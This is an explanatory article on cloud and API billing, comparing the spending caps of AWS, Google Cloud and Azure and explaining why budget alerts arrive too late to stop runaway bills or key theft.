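# Postpaid cloud and API billing: spending caps, runaway bills and agent budgets

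## How metered use becomes a bill

Under postpaid billing, or billing in arrears, a customer uses a service first and pays for it later. Household electricity usually works this way, as do most services of the large cloud providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, which rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet. They charge for quantities such as seconds of processor time, gigabytes of storage or, for AI models, tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and produces. Most of this use happens through an API, an interface through which one program requests work from another. A program can send thousands of requests a minute without anyone monitoring it, and each request adds a little to a debt that the provider collects days or weeks later.

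After receiving a request, the provider checks a credential, runs the service, records the usage, applies a price, shows the customer an estimate, issues an invoice and charges a payment method. The first two steps often take less than a second, but the rest can take a month or more, and the bill can grow substantially in that time.

### Accounts, projects and credentials

A credential is an API key, token or role that proves a caller may use a service. It usually gives access to resources inside a project, which is a container for cloud resources within a customer's account. "Project" is Google's term; AWS customers often use separate accounts for the same purpose. According to Google Cloud's *Find out your Cloud Billing account type and charging cycle*, a billing account defines who pays for a given set of resources. One billing account can pay for many projects, and Google charges their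 total cost to the account's payment method. AWS says larger organizations can similarly consolidate the charges of several accounts.

Google customers enable billing for a whole project, not for individual APIs. Google's *APIs and billing* states that all usage in the project is then charged to the same payment method.

In a sizeable company, finance or a small central cloud team usually controls the billing account and its payment details, while an engineering team typically runs the project. Google's permissions allow this split. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, someone with billing rights on a single project can manage that project's budgets without any permission on the billing account. Credentials come from a security administrator or, quite often, from whichever developer needed one. Anyone with a copy of an API key can generally use it, so the group able to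 add charges may be much larger than the group that pays them.

### The check before the service runs

On AWS, a system called Identity and Access Management (IAM) performs the check. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, each request contains the action the caller wants to perform, the resource, the caller's identity and permission policies, data about the resource, and circumstances such as the network address and the time. IAM matches the credential to an identity that the account trusts, then evaluates the policies that apply. It refuses requests by default, and a single explicit "deny" overrides any number of "allows". Administrators can also attach conditions, such as a date from which a permission takes effect. The check can therefore be very strict about permissions, but the listed contents of a request include no price or balance.

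Google's equivalent check, described in Google Cloud's *Admission Control*, covers the credential, the permissions, abuse status, the status of the customer and the service, whether the customer has enabled the service, and "billing status". The matching error in Google Cloud's client library is "billing disabled", so this last item tests whether billing is switched on, not whether the customer has funds. A project with billing on passes whether it has used $5 or $50,000 of services that month, unless the customer has set one of the newer hard caps (limits that make the provider refuse further billable use). Switching billing off also takes a moment to work. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference entry for this check, gives 60 seconds as the expected delay before a policy change reaches it.

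The check can involve a quota, which is a ceiling on quantity or rate, such as machines, requests or tokens per minute. Google's client library lists a failed quota check among the reasons for refusing a request. Providers set the default quotas, and a project's technical administrators usually request any increases. A quota limits the burn rate, the money a customer is spending per hour, but not the total. Suppose that a quota allows 100 copies of a function to run at once, each with one gigabyte of memory. AWS charges $0.0000166667 per gigabyte of memory per second for its function service in Northern Virginia, so the copies together cost at most about $6 an hour in running time. That charge could easily go unnoticed, but over 30 days it would come to $4,320 without any call exceeding the quota.

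### Card authorization and prepaid credit

Buying a pair of shoes with a card works differently. Before the shop hands over the shoes, it sends the amount to the card's issuer, usually a bank. The issuer compares the amount with the cardholder's available credit and any limits on the card, then approves or declines the payment within seconds. When the merchant cannot know the amount in advance, as at a petrol pump or hotel desk, it commonly asks the issuer to hold an estimated amount first.

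A virtual card is a card number without a physical card. An issuer can create one quickly for a single supplier, employee or purpose, with its own spending limit. A company can also get one for an AI agent, a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps such as booking a flight or calling an API. The limit on that card is called a per-agent card budget, and finance staff usually set it, as they do for the company's other cards. The limit takes effect when a merchant asks the issuer for authorization. A call to a cloud API on a postpaid account sends no such request. The caller presents a credential, and the issuer first receives an amount when the provider charges the card.

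Prepaid credit lies somewhere between the two. The customer buys credit in advance, and the provider deducts usage from it. Google uses this model for the Gemini API (access to its AI models) through a developer site called AI Studio. According to Google Cloud's billing documentation, the minimum purchase is $10, Google deducts costs as the service runs, and the service stops when the credit is gone. Unused credit expires after a year and is mostly non-refundable.

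How firmly prepaid credit limits spending depends on auto-recharge, a setting that buys more credit when the balance falls below a chosen amount (Google calls it auto-reload). In Google's example, a customer buys $50 of credit whenever less than $10 remains. Each purchase is an ordinary card payment, which the issuer can approve or decline. With auto-recharge on, a card limit therefore applies before much of the use, but only in $50 steps, and the issuer can't see what the credit will pay for. Google also warns that it may deduct charges late, so a balance can fall below zero. Google then pauses the service and takes the shortfall out of the next purchase.

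Most of Google's customers can prepay in addition to postpaid billing, but not instead of it. Google assigns a postpaid charging cycle to every account that a customer opens online, and the customer cannot choose which kind of cycle.

### Metering and pricing

Once a request has passed the check, the service does the work, and the usage is counted afterwards. Google requires engineers who build services on its platform to report each operation after it has run, according to Google Cloud's *Package google.api.servicecontrol.v2*. The same report can carry usage data for billing, logs and monitoring data, as Google Cloud's *Telemetry Reporting* describes.

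Google Cloud's *Reporting Billing Metrics* gives an example of a usage report for an imaginary lending library. The report contains the customer's project, a start time and an end time, a city, a cloud location, and the number 10, for ten borrowed books, but no price. Google's billing system keeps a separate price list, matches the count to an entry in it and calculates the charge. If the list has no entry for that kind of usage, the system ignores the count.

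For many services, a provider cannot check a request's price against a budget beforehand because the price depends on how much the request uses. AWS Lambda, the function service in the quota example above, runs a short piece of a customer's code on request and bills for the time the code takes, rounded up to the nearest millisecond. The provider cannot calculate that charge until the code finishes.

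Scale is another obstacle. A large customer may use dozens of services in many regions (separate groups of data centers), and each service produces its own usage records. To check each request against an exact total, the provider would have to keep one running total per customer, which every service in every region would have to read and update before doing any work. This would slow requests down, and a fault in the billing system would stop everything the customer runs, which most customers would consider far worse than a late invoice. Google Cloud instead uses caching and batching in the system behind these checks and reports, and its *Overview* of that system gives performance and availability as the purpose.

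Usage is reported in small batches at first and over longer intervals later. In client documentation reproduced in Debian's *servicecontrol_v1.services.html*, Google tells developers to group reports for up to five seconds to cut traffic, but no longer, because a program that crashes loses whatever it has not yet sent. Google Cloud's *Structure of Standard data export* specifies that Google displays the usage and cost of all services in hourly windows. Google Cloud's *Best practices for usage reporting* gives outside firms that sell services to Google's customers up to an hour to report usage.

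Prices also depend on total usage. AWS gives each customer 400,000 free gigabyte-seconds of Lambda time a month (a gigabyte-second is one gigabyte of memory in use for one second), then applies price tiers to the month's total. For organizations that pool their bills, AWS adds up the usage of all their accounts in a region before applying the tiers, so the price of one team's function call can depend on how much another team ran that month.

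Finally, some usage involves no stream of requests. An engineer starts a virtual machine (a rented computer that runs as software on the provider's hardware) with one request, which passes one permission check. The machine then costs money every hour until somebody stops it.

### Estimates, invoices and charges

Customers see estimated charges until the month closes. The AWS Bills page bases its figures on the services metered so far. AWS updates both this page and Cost Explorer, its cost analysis tool, at least once a day, but not necessarily at the same time, so their totals can differ. Rounding and refunds also cause differences. AWS's *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data* states that the invoice determines the amount owed when the figures disagree. Google's cost details usually appear within a day but can take longer.

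The simplest way to collect payment is on a monthly date. AWS finalizes the bill at the start of the new month and charges the customer's default payment method, typically between the 1st and the 5th. According to its invoice FAQ, AWS may also send an out-of-cycle invoice for certain usage missing from the monthly one. Google charges customers on monthly billing on the 2nd for all of the previous month's usage. Large customers often have invoiced billing instead. Google makes their invoice available by the fifth business day of the following month, and they pay by check or bank transfer within an agreed period, such as 30 days.

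Google Cloud puts other online customers on threshold charging, which means it charges the card on the 1st of each month and also whenever the unpaid balance reaches a set amount. That amount might be $100 for a new account, which a customer who spends a steady $40 a day would reach halfway through the third day. Google automatically raises the threshold for accounts in good standing, sometimes several times, up to a final level. Customers cannot choose or edit the amount.

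Google's billing threshold limits how much credit it extends before collecting payment, not how much a customer can spend. According to Google's documentation, it may charge a customer several times in one month, and a charge can exceed the threshold if costs rise quickly. An account with a good payment record gets a higher threshold and so a larger line of credit. The threshold also gives customers early notice of their spending, since a card charge in the first week is hard to overlook. However, the charge may reach the card before Google's reports show what it was for.

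### One function call, from the 3rd of the month to the invoice

Suppose that a program calls a Lambda function at 10:00 on 3 June. The function has one gigabyte of memory, runs for two seconds on a standard x86 processor in Northern Virginia, and belongs to an account that has already used up its free allowance. The times are in UTC, which AWS uses for its billing cycle. At AWS's published prices the call costs:

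- running time: 1 GB × 2 seconds × $0.0000166667 = $0.0000333
- the request itself: $0.20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0000002

The total is $0.0000335, about a three-hundredth of a cent. A million such calls would cost $33.53. The table shows one call's path through the systems that handle it. CloudWatch is AWS's monitoring service.

| Time | System | What it holds about the call |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June, 10:00:00 | IAM | The caller's identity and permissions |
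| 10:00:02 | Lambda | A billed duration of 2,000 milliseconds |
| About 10:00:17 | CloudWatch logs | The same duration, in a log line that the customer can read |
| About 10:01 to 10:02 | CloudWatch metrics | The call and its duration, as part of a one-minute total |
| Probably 4 June | Bills page and Cost Explorer | An estimated cost in dollars, as part of a larger figure |
| Start of July | The invoice | The final cost, as part of June's total |
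| 1 to 5 July | The card issuer | One amount for the whole of June |

The seventeen-second figure comes from a sample log in AWS's *Log and monitor Ruby Lambda functions*, where the line with the billed duration reached CloudWatch about 15 seconds after the function wrote it. AWS does not promise that speed. The one-minute interval for metrics comes from AWS's *Using CloudWatch metrics with Lambda*. The 4 June entry is the least certain in the table, because a daily refresh can only include usage that has already reached the billing system.

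A customer can get a rough figure before 4 June. The log line contains the duration and the memory size, so a program could read it, multiply by the list price and produce an estimate within half a minute. The estimate would ignore discounts and the free allowance, but it would be good enough to reveal a million unexpected calls. Google's spend caps use similar list-price estimates because the actual costs arrive too slowly.

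The charge reaches the card issuer last, about four weeks after the call. AWS sends the issuer a single amount that doesn't list functions or durations, and declining it in July would not undo the usage in June. If the call had run on Google Cloud, in an account just short of a $100 threshold, the charge might have reached the issuer the same day. A customer with invoiced billing and 30 days to pay could settle it in early August, about nine weeks after the two-second call.

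## Why budget alerts arrive too late

A budget alert notifies a customer when recorded or forecast spending passes a threshold, but it does not stop usage. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on Azure budgets states this for Azure, and alerts from AWS and Google Cloud work the same way. All of these alerts depend on cost estimates, so they can cover only usage that the provider has already counted and priced. Somebody then has to read the alert, find the cause of the spending and stop it.

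### How the alerts work

To set up a budget alert, the customer chooses a period (usually a month), a budget amount, and the percentages of that amount at which the provider sends an alert. Each threshold can apply to actual cost (the cost recorded so far) or forecast cost (the provider's estimate for the whole period). Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* gives the example of a $100 budget, where a 50% actual alert goes out once the customer has spent $50 and a 110% forecast alert goes out once Google expects spending to exceed $110 by the end of the period. Google's default thresholds are 50%, 90% and 100% of actual cost.

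AWS Budgets updates its figures up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update. AWS warns that a customer may pass the threshold before the notification arrives and may continue to spend after it. Each alert can go to up to ten email addresses and one topic in AWS's notification service, which can forward it to phones or to a program. AWS sends an actual-cost alert only once per budget period, when the cost first reaches the threshold. If ordinary growth sets off a team's 100% alert on the 20th and someone steals a key on the 25th, the team gets no further alert unless it has also set a higher threshold.

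AWS also offers daily budgets, which compare the previous full day's cost with a fixed amount. AWS uses the previous day because three refreshes a day are too few to catch overspending the same day. A leak that starts shortly after midnight can therefore run for a whole day before it counts toward a daily budget.

Google Cloud says actual costs sometimes take more than 24 hours to appear. By default, Google also subtracts discounts and credits from the cost before comparing it with the budget threshold, which can delay the alert email much further. A start-up with $10,000 in promotional credit could lose nearly all of it to a thief without receiving an email, because its cost after credits would stay near zero. The customer can avoid this by excluding discounts and credits from the budget calculation.

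Azure has the longest documented delays. Cost data typically becomes available within 8 to 24 hours, and Azure evaluates budgets every 24 hours and normally sends an email alert within an hour of the evaluation. Data that arrives just after one evaluation has to wait for the next, so the slowest figures add up to 49 hours between using a resource and receiving an email about it.

Forecast alerts can give earlier warning when costs grow steadily, since the forecast may pass the budget weeks before the actual cost does. They help much less with a sudden theft or a programming error, because the forecast uses the same delayed data. A leak that starts on Tuesday cannot change the forecast until Tuesday's usage reaches the budget system. AWS also needs about five weeks of usage data to produce a forecast, so new accounts don't have one.

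The email may also go to the wrong people. Google sends it by default to administrators and users of the billing account. Project owners receive it only if the budget covers a single project and someone has selected that option. If finance controls the billing account, the first person to read the alert may not know which program is running up the cost or have permission to stop it. AWS and Azure let customers enter the addresses themselves, so the alert can reach an engineer if someone keeps the list up to date.

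### What the delay costs

Spending beyond a budget or cap before usage actually stops is called overshoot. It has a simple upper limit:

**overshoot ≤ peak burn rate × (metering lag + notification time + reaction time)**

Metering lag is the time between the use of a resource and its cost reaching the system that checks the budget, including any wait for the next refresh. Notification time runs from that check until the alert arrives. Reaction time runs from when the alert arrives until usage stops.

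Suppose a customer's spending passes the budget at noon and usage stops at midnight. The overshoot is whatever the customer spent in those twelve hours, which is at most twelve times the highest hourly rate in that period, and exactly that if the rate is constant. This assumes that everything stops at midnight. Any machine or disk that remains adds its own cost.

The table applies the formula to a burn rate of $1,715 an hour, which comes from a real theft of an API key.

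| Total delay | What could cause it | Overshoot at $1,715 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | A program that monitors usage directly and blocks the caller | About $290 |
| 12 hours | The longer of the typical gaps between AWS Budgets updates | About $20,600 |
| 24 hours | A one-day wait for actual costs on Google Cloud | About $41,000 |
| 49 hours | Azure's slowest documented steps, added together | About $84,000 |

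The last three rows leave out reaction time. If the email arrives at 2 a.m. on Saturday and someone reads it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay adds 55 hours, or about $94,000.

Lowering the alert threshold helps little at this rate of spending. With a $1,000 budget and an alert at 50%, the customer has $500 left when spending passes the threshold. At $1,715 an hour, that lasts about seventeen minutes, and the alert may not arrive for most of a day. Google advises customers to set the budget below their available funds to allow for the delay, but 24 hours of spending at this rate comes to about $41,000, far more than the budget.

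Alerts work much better when charges build up slowly. The hundred function copies in the earlier quota example cost about $6 an hour, so a 24-hour delay would add about $144. A forgotten virtual machine is similar, and an email the next day is usually soon enough. The same email settings are nearly useless against a stolen key that gives access to an expensive service.

### Stops that customers build themselves

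A customer can reduce reaction time by having software respond to the alert. AWS's *COST02-BP05 Implement cost controls* (2022) recommends notifications first and enforcement through permissions as a second step. AWS (2020) had already introduced a tool for this, called budget actions, which can do one of three things when a budget passes a threshold:

- attach a restrictive IAM policy to a user, group or role
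- attach a service control policy, which restricts a whole account within an organization
- stop particular virtual machines or databases

According to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, the customer decides whether an action runs automatically or waits for a person's approval.

A policy that forbids starting new virtual machines also blocks legitimate work, such as adding capacity on a busy sales day. AWS resets such policies at the start of each budget period, so with a monthly budget the block can last for weeks unless someone removes it. The policy doesn't stop machines that are already running, so they continue to cost money.

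A budget action that stops machines also takes down whatever depends on them, such as a shop's website. It covers only the virtual machines and databases that the customer selected, so it misses functions, storage, calls to AI models and any machine that a thief starts later. If the customer uses AWS Auto Scaling to keep a set number of machines running, that feature restarts or replaces any that the action stops. AWS therefore advises customers to add a second action that removes the permissions Auto Scaling uses to start machines. A central team cannot use these actions to stop machines in another account, although it can apply a service control policy there.

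AWS also publishes a free, open-source tool for newcomers, Budget Controls for AWS. It emails the customer at 80% of the budget. At 90%, it reports, stops or permanently deletes each supported resource, depending on the resource's label. The default label is "Inform", so a customer who does not change it gets only more emails. AWS says the tool works in one account and one region, supports only a few types of resource, and normally acts at most once a month. If someone restarts the stopped machines, the tool will not stop them again until the next month unless the customer raises the budget.

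Another AWS design revokes developers' access when a budget passes its threshold. AWS presents this "circuit breaker" as a way to stop developers from creating more resources in test accounts. It interrupts everyone working in the account, including developers who had nothing to do with the cost. Existing resources can continue to add charges, and removing staff sign-in rights would not normally disable a separate API key that a thief has copied.

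Google's standard recipe is more drastic. The customer connects a budget to Pub/Sub, Google's messaging service, which receives the budget's status several times a day. Each message starts a small program that disconnects the project from its billing account if the cost exceeds the budget. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* says this terminates every Google Cloud service in the project, including the free ones. If the shutdown program runs in the same project, it stops too. Google eventually deletes the project's resources, so using this method on a live product risks losing data as well as availability.

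Even with this recipe, spending can exceed the budget, because the program has to wait for a budget message and usage that Google has not yet counted can still appear on the bill. The shutdown also leaves the customer's other projects running. Google's setup script gives the program administrator rights over the billing account, so a mistake in the program or a break-in could affect every project that the account pays for.

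The code that shuts off billing can fail without anyone noticing. Google's Python sample starts in a simulation mode that only logs "Billing disabled" until the customer changes a setting. The forum post *Mistake in guide* reports that the published JavaScript version looks for the budget data in the wrong place and no longer works, although it used to work in the poster's organization. One post is weak evidence of how many customers have the problem, but it is worth testing a shutdown with a small budget, because a broken one may go unnoticed until the project goes over budget.

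A milder version stops virtual machines and leaves storage alone. Google Cloud's *Control resource usage with notifications* describes a research project that shuts down its machines and keeps its results. The published code stops machines in only one zone, a single location within a region, so machines elsewhere keep running. Stopping machines also doesn't prevent someone from calling an AI model with a stolen key, since those calls don't need the customer's machines.

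Azure customers can connect a budget to an action group, which triggers automated steps. In an example from Microsoft's *Manage costs with budgets*, a customer with a $1,000 budget stops optional virtual machines at 80% and all virtual machines at 100%. This makes sense if costs rise over several days. At $1,715 an hour, however, spending would go from 80% to 100% in seven minutes, and Azure evaluates budgets once every 24 hours. Azure would probably detect both thresholds in the same evaluation and stop the important machines along with the optional ones. Other services would continue to add charges.

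Quotas don't depend on cost data. They lower the burn rate in the formula, while the other methods shorten the reaction time. A customer who accepts at most $1,000 of overshoot and expects a 24-hour delay would need quotas that hold total spending below about $42 an hour.

However, a quota that low might also refuse real customers during a busy hour. Holding a month's spending to $1,000 through quotas alone would require a constant ceiling of about $1.39 an hour, which would make little sense for a service that is quiet at night and busy at noon. Quotas also apply to particular services, often in particular regions, so the permitted spending adds up across all of them. A quota on virtual machines doesn't limit token use, and one on requests per minute may still allow very expensive requests.

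A provider can enforce a cap inside its own service and use faster cost estimates, as Google does with its spend caps. A customer's own shutdown program depends on the budget data it receives, and in July 2026 AWS's data was wrong.

### The AWS estimate error of July 2026

At 7:38 p.m. Pacific time on 16 July 2026, AWS began showing customers false cost estimates. According to the closing statement reproduced in The Stack (2026), a configuration change in the system that computes bills caused the error. The system uses unit conversion data to turn usage into charges, and the change made updates to this data fail, which inflated individual charges. The inflated figures then reached the billing pages and set off budget and cost anomaly alerts.

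AWS's internal alarms detected the anomaly at 7:46 p.m., eight minutes after the error began. The alarms should have limited the damage, but they neither halted the calculation nor alerted engineers. AWS learned of the problem from customer complaints at 12:19 a.m., four hours and 33 minutes after the detection. It posted its first public notice at about 1:30 a.m., judging by the copy in IsDown's *Inaccurate Estimated Billing Data* (2026).

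By then Bill Radjewski, who runs a college football statistics site, had received an alert for $1.5 billion and a forecast of $3 billion by 1 August, according to TechSpot (2026). His monthly bill had never exceeded two cents. Dan Harvey of the British charity Learning Through Landscapes had found an estimate of $7.8 billion after a previous bill of 43 cents. He said he and his technical support team searched the account in "full panic mode".

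Customers had reason to doubt estimates in the billions. The Stack also reported estimates that had risen sharply but were still believable, and these were more dangerous because a company that normally spends $20,000 a month and sees $90,000 could easily conclude that someone has stolen a key.

AWS paused its estimate calculations at around 4 a.m. to keep the false figures from growing. It then tried to restore the last accurate data and undo the recent change, according to iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* (2026). Undoing the change did not solve the problem. AWS announced at about 10 a.m. that it had found the cause and begun correcting the data, although its closing statement puts the discovery at noon. The correction took longer than AWS expected. According to the closing statement, the error ended at 6 a.m. on 18 July, more than 34 hours after it began.

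The pause created a less visible risk for customers whose estimates looked normal. They continued to see the old figures while AWS calculated no new ones. If a real leak had started in one of those accounts that morning, AWS Budgets would probably have had no new data to trigger an alert.

The false figures also reached third-party cost-tracking tools. Cloudability's *AWS* (2026), an incident notice, warned that its cost figures might be inflated because it imports AWS's cost reports. Cloudability declared the incident over on 21 July, three days after the end date in AWS's statement. DoiT (2026) reported a similar problem and resolved it on 19 July. A customer who checked AWS's estimate against one of these tools could have found the same wrong number and taken it as confirmation. Usage logs and metrics would have been a better check, because they record requests and running time without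 using the billing system's prices.

AWS says that the error affected estimates and not actual bills. Some customers still seem to have damaged their own systems while trying to stop the charges. N2WS's *AWS's Billing Bug* (2026) reports that some deleted storage buckets, functions and even entire accounts. This is only moderate evidence, because N2WS sells backup software, names no customer and describes the fault as a display bug, which doesn't match AWS's explanation. In a more specific first-hand post, *Ask HN*, the user mstolpm reports having a $5 alert threshold and receiving a forecast of $3,005,575,870.47 for an account that had not been actively used in a year. The user mentions having "already disabled" things in the account, though disabling a service does less harm than deleting it.

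Automatic budget actions could have done similar damage without anyone panicking. Like alerts, they run at a threshold, so a false estimate could have led AWS to block new machines or stop existing ones. nocode.tech raised this possibility but named no affected customer. AWS's closing statement mentions false budget and anomaly alerts but no budget actions, and there appears to be no confirmed public case. Some actions may well have run without being reported, since a company has little reason to announce that its servers stopped for an hour.

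AWS has since corrected its alarms so that they immediately halt the calculation and notify engineers. Customers can also require a person to approve each budget action, which allows time to question an absurd figure. But this brings back the delay that the action was meant to remove. In a real theft at $1,715 an hour, waiting eight hours overnight for approval would cost $13,720.

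## Hard caps from AWS, Google Cloud and Azure

With a hard cap, the provider itself stops usage, so the customer does not need to build a shutdown program. Google Cloud opened its spend caps to the public in July 2026, and AWS began releasing spend limits two months later. Azure has had a spending limit for years, but only on subscriptions that run on credit.

### AWS spend limits

AWS announced spend limits on 16 September 2026 as part of a new sign-up process. According to Help Net Security's *AWS’s new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions*, the rollout is gradual and covers new customers only. Each new customer gets a "project", which is one AWS account plus settings for sharing it. A customer can set limits on up to ten projects.

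Most established customers therefore still depend on the alerts and budget actions described above. In *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, dated 4 December 2026, the consultancy Convective wrote that AWS sells no hard limit and advised readers to build one from alerts, automatic denials, separate accounts and similar measures. Convective sells cloud services, so it has an interest in this advice, but it also works with existing accounts every day.

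AWS offers spend limits only on its paid plan. Beginners on the free plan don't need one because AWS cannot bill them, as the AWS developer advocate Vogel explains in *You Deleted Everything and AWS Is Still Charging You*. AWS closes a free-plan account when its credits run out or after six months.

The lowest limit a customer can set is $20 a month or AWS's conservative estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. AWS bases the estimate on the month so far, the resources now running and the previous month's activity. A project that spent $400 last month probably can't have a $50 limit this month, and a customer who wants a limit below the minimum has to shut down resources first. AWS says it sets a minimum because reaching the limit is disruptive and shouldn't happen through ordinary variation in usage. The limit applies before tax, so a customer with a $50 limit and a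 20% tax rate could owe $60.

When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses it and stops all its resources but keeps the data. The owner can restart the project by raising the limit, although some resources may need a manual restart. If the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

It's unclear whether a paused project restarts when a new month begins. AWS's September announcement described a project as paused "for that month", which suggests it does. But AWS's reference documentation gives raising the limit as the way to reactivate a project, and a 90-day deletion period would make little sense if every pause ended within 31 days. Customers should probably assume that a paused project stays paused.

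#### The earlier controls

AWS sends notifications at 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit, and also when the project is on course to reach it within ten days. The customer can switch on three further controls, which act before the limit:

- About seven days before the project would reach its limit, AWS blocks new resources. Running ones continue, but automatic scaling can't add machines on a busy day.
- About five days before, AWS pauses idle resources. A virtual machine counts as idle if its processor use never reached 5% in the past 14 days and it moved less than 5 MB of network data a day.
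- About four days before, AWS pauses the active resources that cost the most.

Suppose a project has a $200 limit and spends $10 every day. It would reach the limit after 20 days, so AWS would block new resources after day 13, pause idle ones after day 15 and target the expensive ones after day 16. The project would have spent only $160 by then. In practice, the earlier steps would lower the daily cost and delay the later ones.

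"Pause" is a generous word for the last control. This is what AWS does to the four kinds of resource whose treatment it describes:

| Resource | What AWS does | How the customer gets it back |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Copies the attached disks to snapshots, then terminates the machine and releases its fixed IP addresses | Starts a new machine from the snapshots |
| Database | Stops it, and stops it again if it restarts after seven days | Starts it again |
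| Lambda function | Disables whatever triggers it and removes any capacity reserved for it | Reconnects the triggers and reserves capacity again |
| Reserved capacity for an AI model | Deletes the reservation, along with the weights of any custom model | Retrains the custom model from the original data |

A customer may have spent days and a good deal of money producing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. AWS doesn't touch the training data, but retraining costs money again. The virtual machine is easier to replace, though anything in its memory is lost and outside systems that used the old IP address won't find the new one. Snapshots and the storage of stopped databases continue to cost a little. All of this can happen to a project that is still 20% under its limit, so the control is a poor choice for anyone who keeps a custom model in the project.

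It also doesn't fully protect against a stolen key. For AI models, the step AWS describes is deleting reserved capacity. That alone would not stop a thief, who would normally make pay-per-token calls that need no reservation.

#### How fast the pause is, and who pays for the delay

The seven-day, five-day and four-day controls depend on a forecast, so they suit costs that build up gradually. At $1,715 an hour, the rate in the key theft mentioned earlier, a project would reach a $200 limit in seven minutes, too fast for the three controls to act separately.

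AWS does not say how quickly the pause follows, but it describes spend limits as a type of AWS Budgets. If spend limits use the same data as other budgets, which is updated at most three times a day, a thief could continue for about eight hours and use $13,720 worth of services against a $200 limit.

The customer may not have to pay that. AWS describes the limit as "the most you'll pay per month for a project", which suggests that AWS absorbs the overshoot. But to reactivate a paused project, the owner must set a new limit of at least the month's spending so far plus "any usage that was not charged". In the theft example, the owner would have to accept a limit of about $13,720 to restart the project that month. AWS doesn't say whether it would then bill the $13,520 it hadn't charged, but the rule makes little sense unless it would. An owner in this position should ask AWS before raising the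 limit.

AWS enforces the limit without delay for one kind of purchase, domain names. A domain name has a fixed price, so AWS can compare it with the limit beforehand, and it refuses a purchase that would go over.

### Google Cloud spend caps

Google first announced spend caps in April 2026 for a small group of customers, according to heise's *Google Cloud hits the brakes on AI costs*. The public preview followed on 28 July. That day, Google product manager Nambi (2026) presented the caps as protection against a runaway model, an infinite loop or a very large query in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*.

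A Google cap covers a single service in a single project for one calendar month. Only four services are eligible:

- the Gemini API
- the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, where companies build and run AI systems
- Cloud Run, which runs a customer's programs on demand
- Cloud Run functions, Google's equivalent of AWS Lambda

A company with ten projects that use all four services would need forty caps, which it can create through Google's budget API. The caps don't cover virtual machines or databases, so they won't stop a thief whose stolen credential can start virtual machines. Customers who buy Google Cloud through a reseller can't use spend caps.

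#### What the cap measures

Google counts spending toward a cap at list prices, ignoring discounts and credits. A customer with a 20% discount would reach a $1,000 cap after $800 in actual charges.

A cap that counts usage before credits are applied would help the start-up with $10,000 in promotional credit. A $500 cap on the Gemini API would block the thief after about $500 of usage at list price, leaving most of the credit unspent.

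Nambi says that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. At $1,715 an hour, a five-minute delay costs about $143 and a day's delay about $41,000. Google makes no such promise for Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. According to Google Cloud, services without fast estimates are subject to the normal reporting delay. A cap on those services may act no faster than an ordinary alert, although it does stop usage when it acts.

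Google states that the customer pays for any overshoot, and it advises setting the cap slightly below the real maximum. That small margin is reasonable for a delay of a few minutes, but a customer who might wait a day would need a much larger one.

#### What stops and what doesn't

Once the estimate exceeds the cap, Google blocks new requests to that service in that project. It finishes requests already in progress and charges for them. It deletes nothing, and other services and projects keep running.

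Storage and other persistent resources keep adding charges, as do fixed commitments, where a customer agrees to buy a set amount in exchange for a lower price. The block also applies to usage under these commitments, so a company can pay the flat rate for capacity that its own cap prevents it from using. This makes capping a service riskier for a customer with a large commitment.

The cap lifts automatically on the 1st of the next month, and spending is counted from zero again. If a thief still has a working key, a $500 cap allows another $500 of spending each month until someone revokes the key, which is easy to forget when the reset happens quietly.

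A person can also lift the cap by hand, after which the service may take up to an hour to recover fully. The cap then stays off for the rest of the month unless someone also raises the amount. For example, if a bug uses up a $500 cap on the 5th and an engineer fixes it and lifts the cap, no cap would stop a second bug on the 12th. It is safer to raise the cap immediately after lifting it, say to $800, which makes it active again. Moving the project to another billing account also removes its caps and lifts any block in force.

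### The Azure spending limit

Azure organizes resources into subscriptions, which serve roughly the same purpose as Google's projects. The type of subscription determines whether Microsoft enforces a limit:

| Azure subscription | What happens when the money runs out |
|---|---|
| Free account, with $200 of credit for 30 days | The spending limit stops the services |
| Visual Studio and other developer subscriptions with monthly credit | The spending limit stops the services |
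| Start-up credits | Microsoft converts the subscription to pay-as-you-go and charges for further use |
| Pay-as-you-go | No spending limit, only budget alerts and the automated steps a customer attaches to them |
| Commitment plans | The same as pay-as-you-go |

Azure's spending limit equals the subscription's credit. Microsoft's *Change Azure DevTest offers & remove limits* describes developer subscriptions with limits of $50 or $150 a month and suggests removing the limit when a critical project needs more. In *Spending limit to a Pay As you go Subscription*, a Microsoft employee told bayali (2022) that the limit works only on credit-based subscriptions. In *how do i put a limit on my monthly payment amount*, a Microsoft forum adviser told Ким that other customers don't see the option in their account and can't enable it.

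These answers are fairly old, but the free account's terms, in a copy from August 2026, are consistent with them. Microsoft requires customers who want to continue after the credit runs out to remove the spending limit and move to pay-as-you-go. So customers lose the hard cap when they start spending their own money.

According to Microsoft's *Azure spending limit*, when a subscription reaches the limit, Microsoft takes the deployed resources out of production and stops the virtual machines, and settings such as virtual IP addresses are lost. An account administrator who has removed the limit can turn it back on for the start of the next billing period, but only on subscriptions whose credit covers several months, which excludes the free account and its 30-day credit.

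When a start-up's Azure credit runs out, Microsoft begins charging for the same resources. Start-ups have to be especially careful because their credit looks much like a student's, and someone who has used a free Azure account might expect everything to stop.

### The three clouds compared

| | AWS spend limit | Google Cloud spend cap | Azure spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A whole project, for up to ten projects | One of four services in one project | One credit-based subscription |
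| Trigger | The month's cost before tax reaches the limit | The month's estimated cost at list price exceeds the cap | The credit runs out |
| What stops | All resources in the project | New requests to that service | The deployed services and virtual machines |
| What keeps billing | Nothing above the limit, as AWS describes it | Storage, running machines, fixed commitments and every uncapped service | Purchases that the credit can't cover, such as support plans |
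| Who can lift it | The project owner | Anyone with the spend cap permission on the billing account or the project | The account administrator |
| Who pays the overshoot | Apparently AWS, at least until the owner reactivates the project | The customer | Apparently Microsoft, since paid use begins only after the customer removes the limit |

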